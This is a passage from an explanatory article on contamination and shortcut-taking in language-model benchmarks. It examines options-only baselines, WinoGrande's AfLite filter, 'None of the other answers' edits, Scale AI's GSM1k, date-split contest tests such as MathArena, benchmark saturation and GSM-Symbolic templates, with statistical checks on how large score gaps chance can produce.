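All ten models solved 18% of the HellaSwag questions without the opening. The false endings help explain why. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used to annotate the questions, flagged implausible wording among the false endings of 85.1% of them. One such ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Grammatical errors or typos appeared among the false endings of 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the correct endings. An algorithm selected the false endings to fool the models of 2019, but newer models write much better than the first GPT, which generated those endings.

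A model could also answer correctly without the question because it has memorised the answers. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because many wrong answers also stayed the same when the opening was removed, and a model that had memorised the answer key would not give wrong answers. On average, 68% of predictions did not change, and they conclude that the question's text was not decisive in about that share of cases.

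A high options-only score shows that a model could have got much of its full score without the intended inference, but not that it did, since it may reach the same answer by a different route when it also sees the opening. Qwen2.5 32B missed 30% of the questions when it saw only the endings. Given the opening as well, it answered about five in six of those correctly, far more than guessing would yield.

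### Clues in the options, and guesses at the question

Choosing the right answer without seeing the question can take some skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The researchers then sorted 180 chains of thought by strategy. Some models used shallow clues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question.

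On ARC, when a model guessed the question from its options and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original's meaning 83% of the time. When it chose wrongly, its guess matched 9% of the time. Inferring the question is a form of reasoning, though not the form the test's designers intended to measure. A contaminated model could also recall the question from its options. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, although none of the guesses copied a question exactly. Their evidence also assumes that the steps the models wrote reflect how they chose their answers.

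Changing an option can show whether a particular clue mattered. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle.

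In other cases, the clues are simple enough that no inference is needed. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks, that scores almost 80% on the benchmark TruthfulQA without reading the questions. Such a tree can't reconstruct a missing question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (September 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models were given only the options and, in 11 of 12 settings, beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

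Questions that a model can answer from the options alone may just be easy. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for auditing benchmarks, reports that models score much higher on questions that they can also answer this way. The toolkit considers how the models succeeded before it flags a question for a shortcut, and accuracy on the flagged questions is, if anything, slightly lower than on the others. Counting every options-only success as a shortcut would therefore overstate how much shortcuts inflate scores.

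Options can help a model that has the question, too. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and defined exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is accuracy with the options and A_FT is accuracy when the model must write its own answer. Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions without seeing the options. If it guessed on the rest, it would score 70% with them. If it actually scores 90%, then E is 20 points.

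Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference may partly reflect strict grading of written answers, but only about 23% of the reasoning models' extra successes came from choosing the option closest to an answer they had already worked out. Using more and harder wrong options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the original MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, has four. After adjusting for chance, reasoning models still gained more from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than other models gained on MMLU. Raman and colleagues recommend showing models the options only after they have reasoned, although a reasoning model can still reconsider its answer then.

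### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed to prevent shortcuts. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase and contain an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published a pair in 1972 about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence.

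The two sentences in a Winograd schema offer the same two candidate answers, such as a trophy and a suitcase, but differ in a word that changes which answer is correct. A model that picks the trophy regardless of that word will get exactly one of the two right. To do better than 50%, it has to respond to the changed word. But that word may itself be associated with only one of the candidates. Levesque and his co-authors warned against pairs such as one in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. Despite this warning, Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection could be answered by association.

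Experts had to write these schemas by hand, which kept the collection small. For WinoGrande, published in 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences and used an algorithm called AfLite to remove the easy ones. It works as follows:

1. A language model, RoBERTa, turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. The algorithm trains many simple linear classifiers on random samples of these lists and has each one predict the answers to the remaining sentences.
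3. It discards sentences whose answers the classifiers predict correctly at least 75% of the time, starting with the most predictable.
4. It repeats the process until few such sentences remain.

AfLite is based on the assumption that a linear classifier is too simple to draw an inference, so its success must come from a pattern in the wording. But the RoBERTa embeddings it uses may already contain the result of an inference, in which case AfLite also discards sentences that RoBERTa resolved by inference. AfLite kept 12,282 sentences, on which the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. Because AfLite selects for difficulty, a model's lower score on the filtered set doesn't show that it relied on association on the unfiltered set.

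The best program in a 2016 Winograd schema competition got 58% right, but in 2019 a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the 273 original schemas. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023.

Scoring whole pairs is a better test than scoring single sentences, because a model that ignores the changed word gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. A model with accuracy A on sentences can solve as few as 2A − 1 of the pairs, so one that gets 80% of sentences right could solve anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues applied this stricter rule to popular language models without fine-tuning, and the models did no better than chance. Pair scoring requires both sentences, but AfLite filtered sentences individually and could discard one of the two.

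Gemma's 50% on WinoGrande without the sentence, in the table above, is limited evidence that the filter worked, because the options are usually just two names or nouns, which give a model hardly anything to base a choice on. A more demanding control would remove only the reason and keep the rest of the sentence, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase".

### Why commonsense is harder to control than arithmetic

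A researcher can refresh the arithmetic problem about Natalia's clips by changing 48 to 50 and computing the new answer, 75, but no formula gives the answer to a new commonsense question like the one about Sammy. People have to write the question, and its answer is right only in the sense that most people would agree with it. Chizhov and colleagues' annotations suggest that 8.0% of HellaSwag's questions have more than one acceptable ending. If the share of such questions differs between an old test and its replacement, a gap of a few points between a model's scores on the two may come from the answer keys.

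Commonsense tests are also hard to interpret because they partly measure knowledge. Someone who has never learned that a container must be larger than its contents can't resolve the sentence about the trophy, however well they reason. Recalling that fact is legitimate, but recalling the sentence and its answer is not, and a right answer doesn't show which the model did. An arithmetic problem with new numbers mostly requires the same few rules, but a new commonsense question often requires a different fact. A model may fail the new question because it lacks that fact, even if it never memorised the old question.

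### Replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers"

One way to avoid these difficulties is to keep the question and change the options. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that associates the question with its old answer can no longer choose that answer and has to reject the remaining options. The edit requires no new facts or questions. A journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

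The team tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and on UNED-Access 2024, a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Every one lost accuracy, as these results for MMLU in English illustrate:

| Model | Original | Edited | Accuracy gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 points | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 points | 27% |
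| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 points | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 points | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 48 points | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 points | 86% |

The study reports drops of 10% to 93% relative to each model's original score, a measure that favours models that started low. DeepSeek-R1-70B dropped 10% on the English version of UNED-Access, from a starting score of only 60%. It scored 77% on the Spanish version.

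The two models trained to reason had the smallest drops on MMLU. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B, is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on chains of thought. Its pretraining was probably much like Llama-3-70B's, yet its drop was a quarter as large, so the drop can't simply measure how much a model has memorised. The instructions also told models to reply with only a letter, so only the reasoning models could work through a question before answering.

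The team compared the two tests to look for contamination. If leaked questions had inflated the original scores, blocking recall should lower scores more on MMLU, which is public, than on the private test. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private test. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the tests cover different subjects, and some of the private questions have three options instead of four. Leaks don't seem to have changed the ranking of models much, since *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* reports a correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two tests.

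Translation should weaken recall of exact wording, so if the models were contaminated, their drops should also be smaller on translated questions. The 2025 preprint's abstract reports this pattern, but its average drops were slightly larger after translation. On MMLU the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private test it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The journal version describes the differences between languages as minimal. Either memorised wording contributed little or the models could recall answers across languages.

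### Whether the edited questions are simply harder

Students also find questions harder when "None of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment in which students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, so a drop like this does not by itself show memorisation. In the paper's own tests, the scores of 28 models fell from 73.8% to 35.0% on MMLU questions, although the models could write out their reasoning first.

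The edit may also leave a question without a clear answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and once that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a tempting choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such cases, and it classed 73% of questions in science and mathematics as suitable for the edit, but only 50% in the social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose existing options clashed with the new one, which left about 95% of MMLU, so some of the model errors they counted may be reasonable choices.

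Medical questions provide a cleaner comparison because a clinician checked every edit. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began with 100 exam questions and kept the 68 for which the clinician confirmed the new answer. All six models wrote out their steps. After the edits, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. Ambiguous questions can't easily explain Llama's 38-point drop, but the test is small and the unfamiliar option could have caused the drop.

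Some models seem to avoid that option. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% on MMLU shows a preference for the others. This preference is learned, but it is not memory of the test questions. The option's wording also affects scores. In Tam and colleagues' experiments, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% when the correct option was "None of the above" and 13.4% when it was "Answer not found".

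Tam and colleagues also made "None of the above" one of the wrong options, and average accuracy fell only to 67.4%. This suggests that the phrase itself doesn't lower accuracy much. However, a model that never chooses it has an advantage in this version, because there is one fewer wrong option it might pick.

Fine-tuning on the new format can remove some of the loss. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the edited questions from 28.5% to 57.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. This was partly because the model had become more likely to choose "None of the above", since its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. But its average over the two versions also rose, from 46.3% to 56.2%, so it had become somewhat better at recognising when "None of the above" was correct.

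Results by subject suggest another explanation, that the edit changes the task. On the private test in English, o3-mini's score did not drop in mathematics but fell almost to chance in literature. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer, find that it is not listed and choose "None of the other answers". In literature, it may need enough information about every remaining option to reject it. A model that can identify the right author or book but has little information about the alternatives would then fail, whether or not the question was in its training data.

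A newer method tests whether models can reject wrong answers, and it does not need the unusual option. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options from several questions into one list, and the model chooses an answer to each question from that list. Researchers can then delete a right answer, leaving its question without one. Pooling makes it harder to find the answer by comparing a few options, because the list also contains plausible answers to the other questions. However, a model that has memorised an item can still pick its answer out of the longer list.

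## New questions written to match an old test

A model may still recognise a multiple-choice question after one of its options is replaced. A control set of entirely new questions avoids this. Researchers write or collect questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in an established test, make sure the models could not have trained on them, and compare the scores. A model that answers some of the old questions from memory should score lower on the new ones. The expected gap is m(1 − r), where m is the share of old questions it answers from memory and r is its accuracy on the rest.

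New questions can turn out slightly harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues' new images did, so researchers have to match the difficulty carefully.

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that the data company Scale AI modelled on GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and composed a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Scale AI chose the step counts so that both tests would have the same mix of short and long problems. The writers could not use chatbots, since a model might have reproduced problems from its training data.

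The question writers produced 2,108 drafts. A second group solved each draft without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every draft on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. An audit reduced these to 1,375. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to match GSM8K's answer sizes.

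Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems looked at groups of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for spotting the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing alone would produce a deviation at least that large about one time in nine, so this is not clear evidence that people could tell the sets apart.

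Problems that look alike may still differ in difficulty, so the team had 14 other people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Discarding every draft on which two solvers disagreed could have made it easier by removing hard problems along with faulty ones. But a trial with 14 people is too small to rule out a difference of a few per cent in either direction, and problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models.

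The team also tested two language models whose training data predate GSM8K, and their scores on the two sets hardly differed. But these models were too weak for the comparison to reveal much. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and it would have scored close to zero on a harder set too.

### Gaps in some models but not in the strongest

The study covered 63 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each question came with five solved problems from GSM8K's training portion. In a second round, the team used solved problems from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format. The first six rows below pair models with similar GSM8K scores:

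| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |

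The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, at 8 points. Scale Labs, the company's research site, reports a maximum drop of 13 points, apparently from an earlier version of the study. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models lost accuracy.

Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores helps control for a difference in difficulty between the two tests. If GSM1k were simply harder, Llama-2-70B should have lost about as much as Phi-2, which started from nearly the same score. The comparison doesn't establish why Phi-2 lost more. *Excess Separability* points out that a model may have adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions without memorising its questions. It suggests first checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets of questions apart by superficial properties alone. Accuracy near 50% would mean that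 the sets were well matched on those properties.

The tendency mentioned earlier, for models that assign GSM8K's text a higher probability to have larger gaps, comes from this study, which found a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the relationship considerably stronger.) Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic solutions, which may have passed on GSM8K's chains of reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models were also exceptions. They assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap, although their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have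 trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

GPT-4o and the other leading models had little or no gap. Either their developers removed the test from the training data, or the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The scores are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true gap could be as large as 2.2. By the formula for the expected gap, the model could then have memorised about 30% of GSM8K.

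Models with large gaps still solved many new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, and Math-Shepherd got three quarters. If the two sets are equally hard, Phi-2's gap corresponds to memorising about an eighth of GSM8K, so it must have reached most of its correct answers there some other way.

By the time Scale AI retired its GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, the top score left little room for a higher one on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Scale AI's *Math* page with 96.6%, so its GSM8K score could be at most 3.4 points higher, even if it had memorised that test. People checked the final answers for this leaderboard, whereas the study had used a program that rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. This change raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 82.4% to 95.2%, a bigger difference than any gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores in the study.

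### How large a gap chance can produce

Even with perfectly matched questions, two scores will differ by chance. If a model gets a share p₁ of n₁ old questions right and p₂ of n₂ new ones, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

When accuracy is near 90% on both GSM8K and GSM1k, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 2.3 points, so a smaller gap is not good evidence of a real difference. At 50% accuracy, the margin grows to 3.9 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many questions in each set.

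With 63 models tested, about three would exceed the margin by chance even if none had a true gap. By the study's z-scores, 17 did worse on GSM1k by more than the margin and two did better, far more than chance would explain. In the second round, 12 did worse by more than the margin, but only five of them were among the original 17. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gap fell from 6.2 points to 2.3, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from scoring 3.1 points higher on GSM1k to scoring 6.4 points lower. The study is therefore better evidence that some models had overfitted than that any particular model had.

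Mathematics contests are much smaller. If a model scores 80% on each of two 30-question contests, the margin of error on the difference between its scores is about 20 points. Evaluators often have a model answer each question several times and average the results, but this helps less than it seems to. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that repeated answers reduce the noise on each problem but don't add independent problems, and it treats the problem as the unit in its significance tests.

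Repeated attempts help less the more consistent the model is, and real models fall between two extremes. If a model always solves the same 24 of the 30 problems and never solves the other six, further attempts add no information and the margin stays at 20 points. Four attempts at each problem cut the margin to 10 points for a model with an 80% chance of solving every problem.

### Splitting questions by date

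Writing a matched test is expensive. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000 for GSM1k. A cheaper option is to use new questions that people write for other purposes, such as contest problems. Each question's publication date shows which models could have trained on it.

LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on programming contest problems and lets evaluators plot accuracy by the month in which the problems appeared. In the first results, DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode had published from September 2023 onwards. A sudden drop like this is more informative than a slow decline, because there is no reason to expect contests to become harder just when one model's training data end. LiveBench, from the same year, covers a wider range of subjects and regularly replaces its questions.

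Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on new mathematics contests within hours or days of the contests' release. They also compared the models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American school exam described earlier. Contests vary in difficulty from year to year, so they used human contestants' scores to adjust for the difference. Suppose the top tenth of contestants solved at least 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that solved 50% in 2025 should then have solved about 60% in 2024, and a score above 60% suggests that it had seen the older problems.

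Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the expected 2024 score, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

With 30 questions a year, chance could produce an excess of 10 to 20 points in a single model. The number of models with an excess is weaker evidence of contamination than one might expect, because they all answered the same 60 questions, and the 2024 exam may have happened to suit language models better than people. The HMMT results make a general advantage on 2024 contests less likely, and QwQ's 40-point excess is too large for chance to explain easily. Contamination is the most plausible explanation overall, but it is uncertain how much it affected most models' scores.

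Scores on new contests are informative even without a comparison. GPT-4o and other models released before September 2024 solved less than 10% of the February 2025 HMMT problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better, and copies of the questions can't explain the difference because o1 was also available before the questions were public. Balunovic and colleagues report that reasoning models' results on older contests generally carried over to newer ones, despite the signs of contamination. The highest scores they report are weaker evidence, because the models may have seen the questions in training. GPT-5, for example, averaged 91.3% across four contests, but it came out in August 2025, months after they had taken place.

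*Beyond Benchmarks*, a May 2026 report on MathArena, describes the original contests as saturated after a single year. The platform's average score had risen from 45% to 84%, even though its maintainers had added harder tests, including research-level questions. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. As with GSM1k, such high scores leave little room for a gap between old and new editions.

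### Secret tests and saturation

Evaluators can also keep a test secret to use it for longer. Scale AI withheld all but 50 of GSM1k's problems for this reason. But secrecy is rarely complete. To test closed models, the company had to send the problems to the developers' servers, so it kept a small set in reserve to check for a leak later.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking the results, and Balunovic and colleagues object that the test's owners may give some developers privileged access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

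In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at whether keeping a test secret keeps it useful. They counted 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Private tests were not systematically less saturated than public ones. The study does not support the conclusion that secrecy is pointless or that leaks don't matter.

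One reason is that the sample contains 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If the true saturation rate were 50% for public tests and 25% for private ones, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a difference of that size could easily go unnoticed.

The definition of saturation matters too. The team's index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

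S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference, and the index S approaches 1 as the scores converge. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated SE as if a test with n questions had only √n, so a 1,000-question test counts as having about 32. LiveCodeBench's top five models were 3.9 points apart, which gives an index of 0.77, or "high" saturation. With the usual standard error for 1,000 questions, the index would be below 0.001 and the models would be easy to distinguish. When the team applied the usual standard error to all their benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on how SE is calculated.

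Saturation does not measure memorisation. Five models that have learned to add will get nearly identical scores on an addition test, whether it is public or private. A leak that helps only one of the five could even spread the scores out and make the test look less saturated. LiveBench has a saturation index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, so the models may share the same weaknesses. Age was one of the best predictors of saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to years of exposure and optimisation. But older tests were also written for weaker models, so general progress would saturate them first even if nobody had trained on them.

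A high score on a test that has stayed secret cannot come from memorised questions, even when the test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

### Old problems and familiar methods

A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a question is new. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 contest problems. Eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 from HMMT had already appeared online in similar form. Most were among the easier problems, so the team judged that the overlap had not affected the overall results. Near-copies raise the score on the new set, which makes the accuracy gap look smaller.

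Removing the old questions that a model has trained on can leave too few for a comparison. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) assembled 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 53 overlapped with the training problems for DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and two more with validation data. Removing them left only two of the 30 problems from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023. A model's score on two problems is almost useless for estimating how it would have done on the whole exam.

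Pattern memorisation is a deeper limitation, because the same routine usually solves a new question of the same type. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. In a GSM1k problem, Bernie breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the question is what he spends on strings in a year. A model that has learned to multiply all the numbers together and then by 52 gets both right, with 624 pages and $468. It would show no gap between its scores on the two tests, even if it could not recognise a problem in which the routine fails. Matching the new problems to the old ones as closely as possible reduces the difficulty confound, but also makes the old routines more likely to work.

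Contest problems are less likely to resemble old questions, since their organisers check that they are original. Balunovic and colleagues argue that such problems require new strategies, unlike questions made by changing the numbers in old ones. But contestants prepare by practising standard techniques on past papers, and models can learn these techniques in the same way. Models that did well on one of three contests (AIME, HMMT and CMIMC) tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations above 0.8. Either a general ability to reason or knowledge of many contest techniques would produce that result.

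## Changing the numbers, names and wording of a question

Researchers can change the details of an existing question instead of writing a matched test by hand. In a question about Natalia selling 48 clips, for example, they might change the number to 50. A model that has memorised the old answer should fail the new version, but one that has memorised the steps for solving the question can still get it right. Detecting memorised steps requires a different kind of edit, such as one that makes the old method invalid.

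### From a question to a template

Srivastava and colleagues applied this idea to competition mathematics in 2024. For Functional MATH, they rewrote problems from the MATH benchmark as code that picks new values and computes the matching answer, so evaluators can generate a fresh test whenever they suspect the last one has leaked. They measured a "reasoning gap", the fall in accuracy from the original problems to the generated ones as a share of the original score. A fall from 50% to 20%, for example, is a gap of 60%. Srivastava and colleagues found gaps of 58% to 80% in the leading models of the time, but cautioned that better instructions might shrink the gaps.

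GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published later that year, does the same for GSM8K. One GSM8K problem describes a collection of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls bring the total to 62 toys. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. To make a template, the researchers replaced the numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions that keep the question solvable:

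- x, y and z (blocks, animals and rings) lie between 5 and 100;
- the total lies between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200;
- x + y + z + answer = total.

The values 60, 50, 40 and 300 satisfy these conditions and give a new problem with the answer 150. Other templates require one number to divide another so that the answer is a whole number. The researchers read ten generated questions per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

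### What GSM-Symbolic found

The study used 100 templates and generated 50 versions of each. This produced 50 test sets, each with one version of every question. The researchers tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from open models with two billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each question came with eight solved examples. The table gives some of the results, with the scores on the variants averaged over the 50 sets:

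| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% |

The researchers reported that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. They suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names of people, places and foods, and made it vary more from set to set.

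The added clauses make a problem longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. The second takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces it to $18.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models do not reason formally. They proposed that models match a question to similar ones in the training data and imitate the steps they find there. One of their arguments was that accuracy fell faster and faster as the researchers added clauses, although the number of steps rose steadily.

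But the number of steps may not rise steadily. The original phone problem takes four operations, and the version with one extra clause takes seven. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time would solve 81% of four-step problems and 70% of seven-step ones, even if it matched nothing to its training data.

Arithmetic errors are only part of the explanation, however. The researchers found that 97.1% of the calculations Gemma 2 9B wrote out for the problems with two extra clauses were correct. At that rate, it should complete eight operations correctly 79% of the time, but it solved only 41.8% of these problems. It must often have set up the wrong calculation. A model that has memorised short routines would do that, and so would one that reasons but loses track in longer problems.

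### How much scores should vary by chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets, since only names and numbers differed. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. A simple calculation shows how much variation to expect. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score, in percentage points, is

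100 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

For Phi-3.5-mini, p is 0.821 and n is 100, so the standard deviation is 3.8 points. Among 50 such scores, the highest and lowest typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or about 17 points. The observed range is slightly smaller, at 15 points.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, and applied it to the added clauses as well. Scores are expected to vary most when accuracy is 50%, so they should vary more as longer problems lower accuracy towards that level. This explains much of the increase in variation, though perhaps not all of it. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 5.0 points on the problems with two extra clauses, and the study reports 6.3.

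In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who really understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it contains. On this view, a model should get every version of a question right or every version wrong, so its score should hardly vary. But Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had solved.

The reply has some merit. The researchers had nearly all the models choose the most probable next token every time, so the same text should always produce the same answer. If changing a name turns a right answer into a wrong one, the name caused the error, and a good reasoner should not be so sensitive to names. But that sensitivity is not evidence of memorisation. The variants were all newly generated, so having seen the original question can't easily explain why a model solves one variant and fails another.

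### Larger numbers and missing information

The drop from the originals to the variants is more relevant to memorisation, but it may also occur because the variants are harder. In the toy problem above, the original total of 62 and the original answer of 14 both lie outside the template's ranges, so the template can't reproduce the original question. The numbers it generates are mostly larger.

To estimate the effect, Ivanova's team gave two models plain addition problems and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and carries. They used the curve to calculate each model's chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For the chat version of Llama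 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers a single template, and models may calculate more accurately when they write out their steps.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and judged the numbers still small enough for the models to handle. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations it wrote out correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over four operations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight.

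Some of the generated questions are also faulty. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one in which Andre catches six cod and sells them all. The question asks how much he earns but gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. Another version has four cod and also gives three weights, so the template apparently changes the number of fish but not the number of weights. A model that points out the missing information gets no credit. One such template among 100 could lower a model's average score by up to one percentage point.

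### Comparing each question with its own variants

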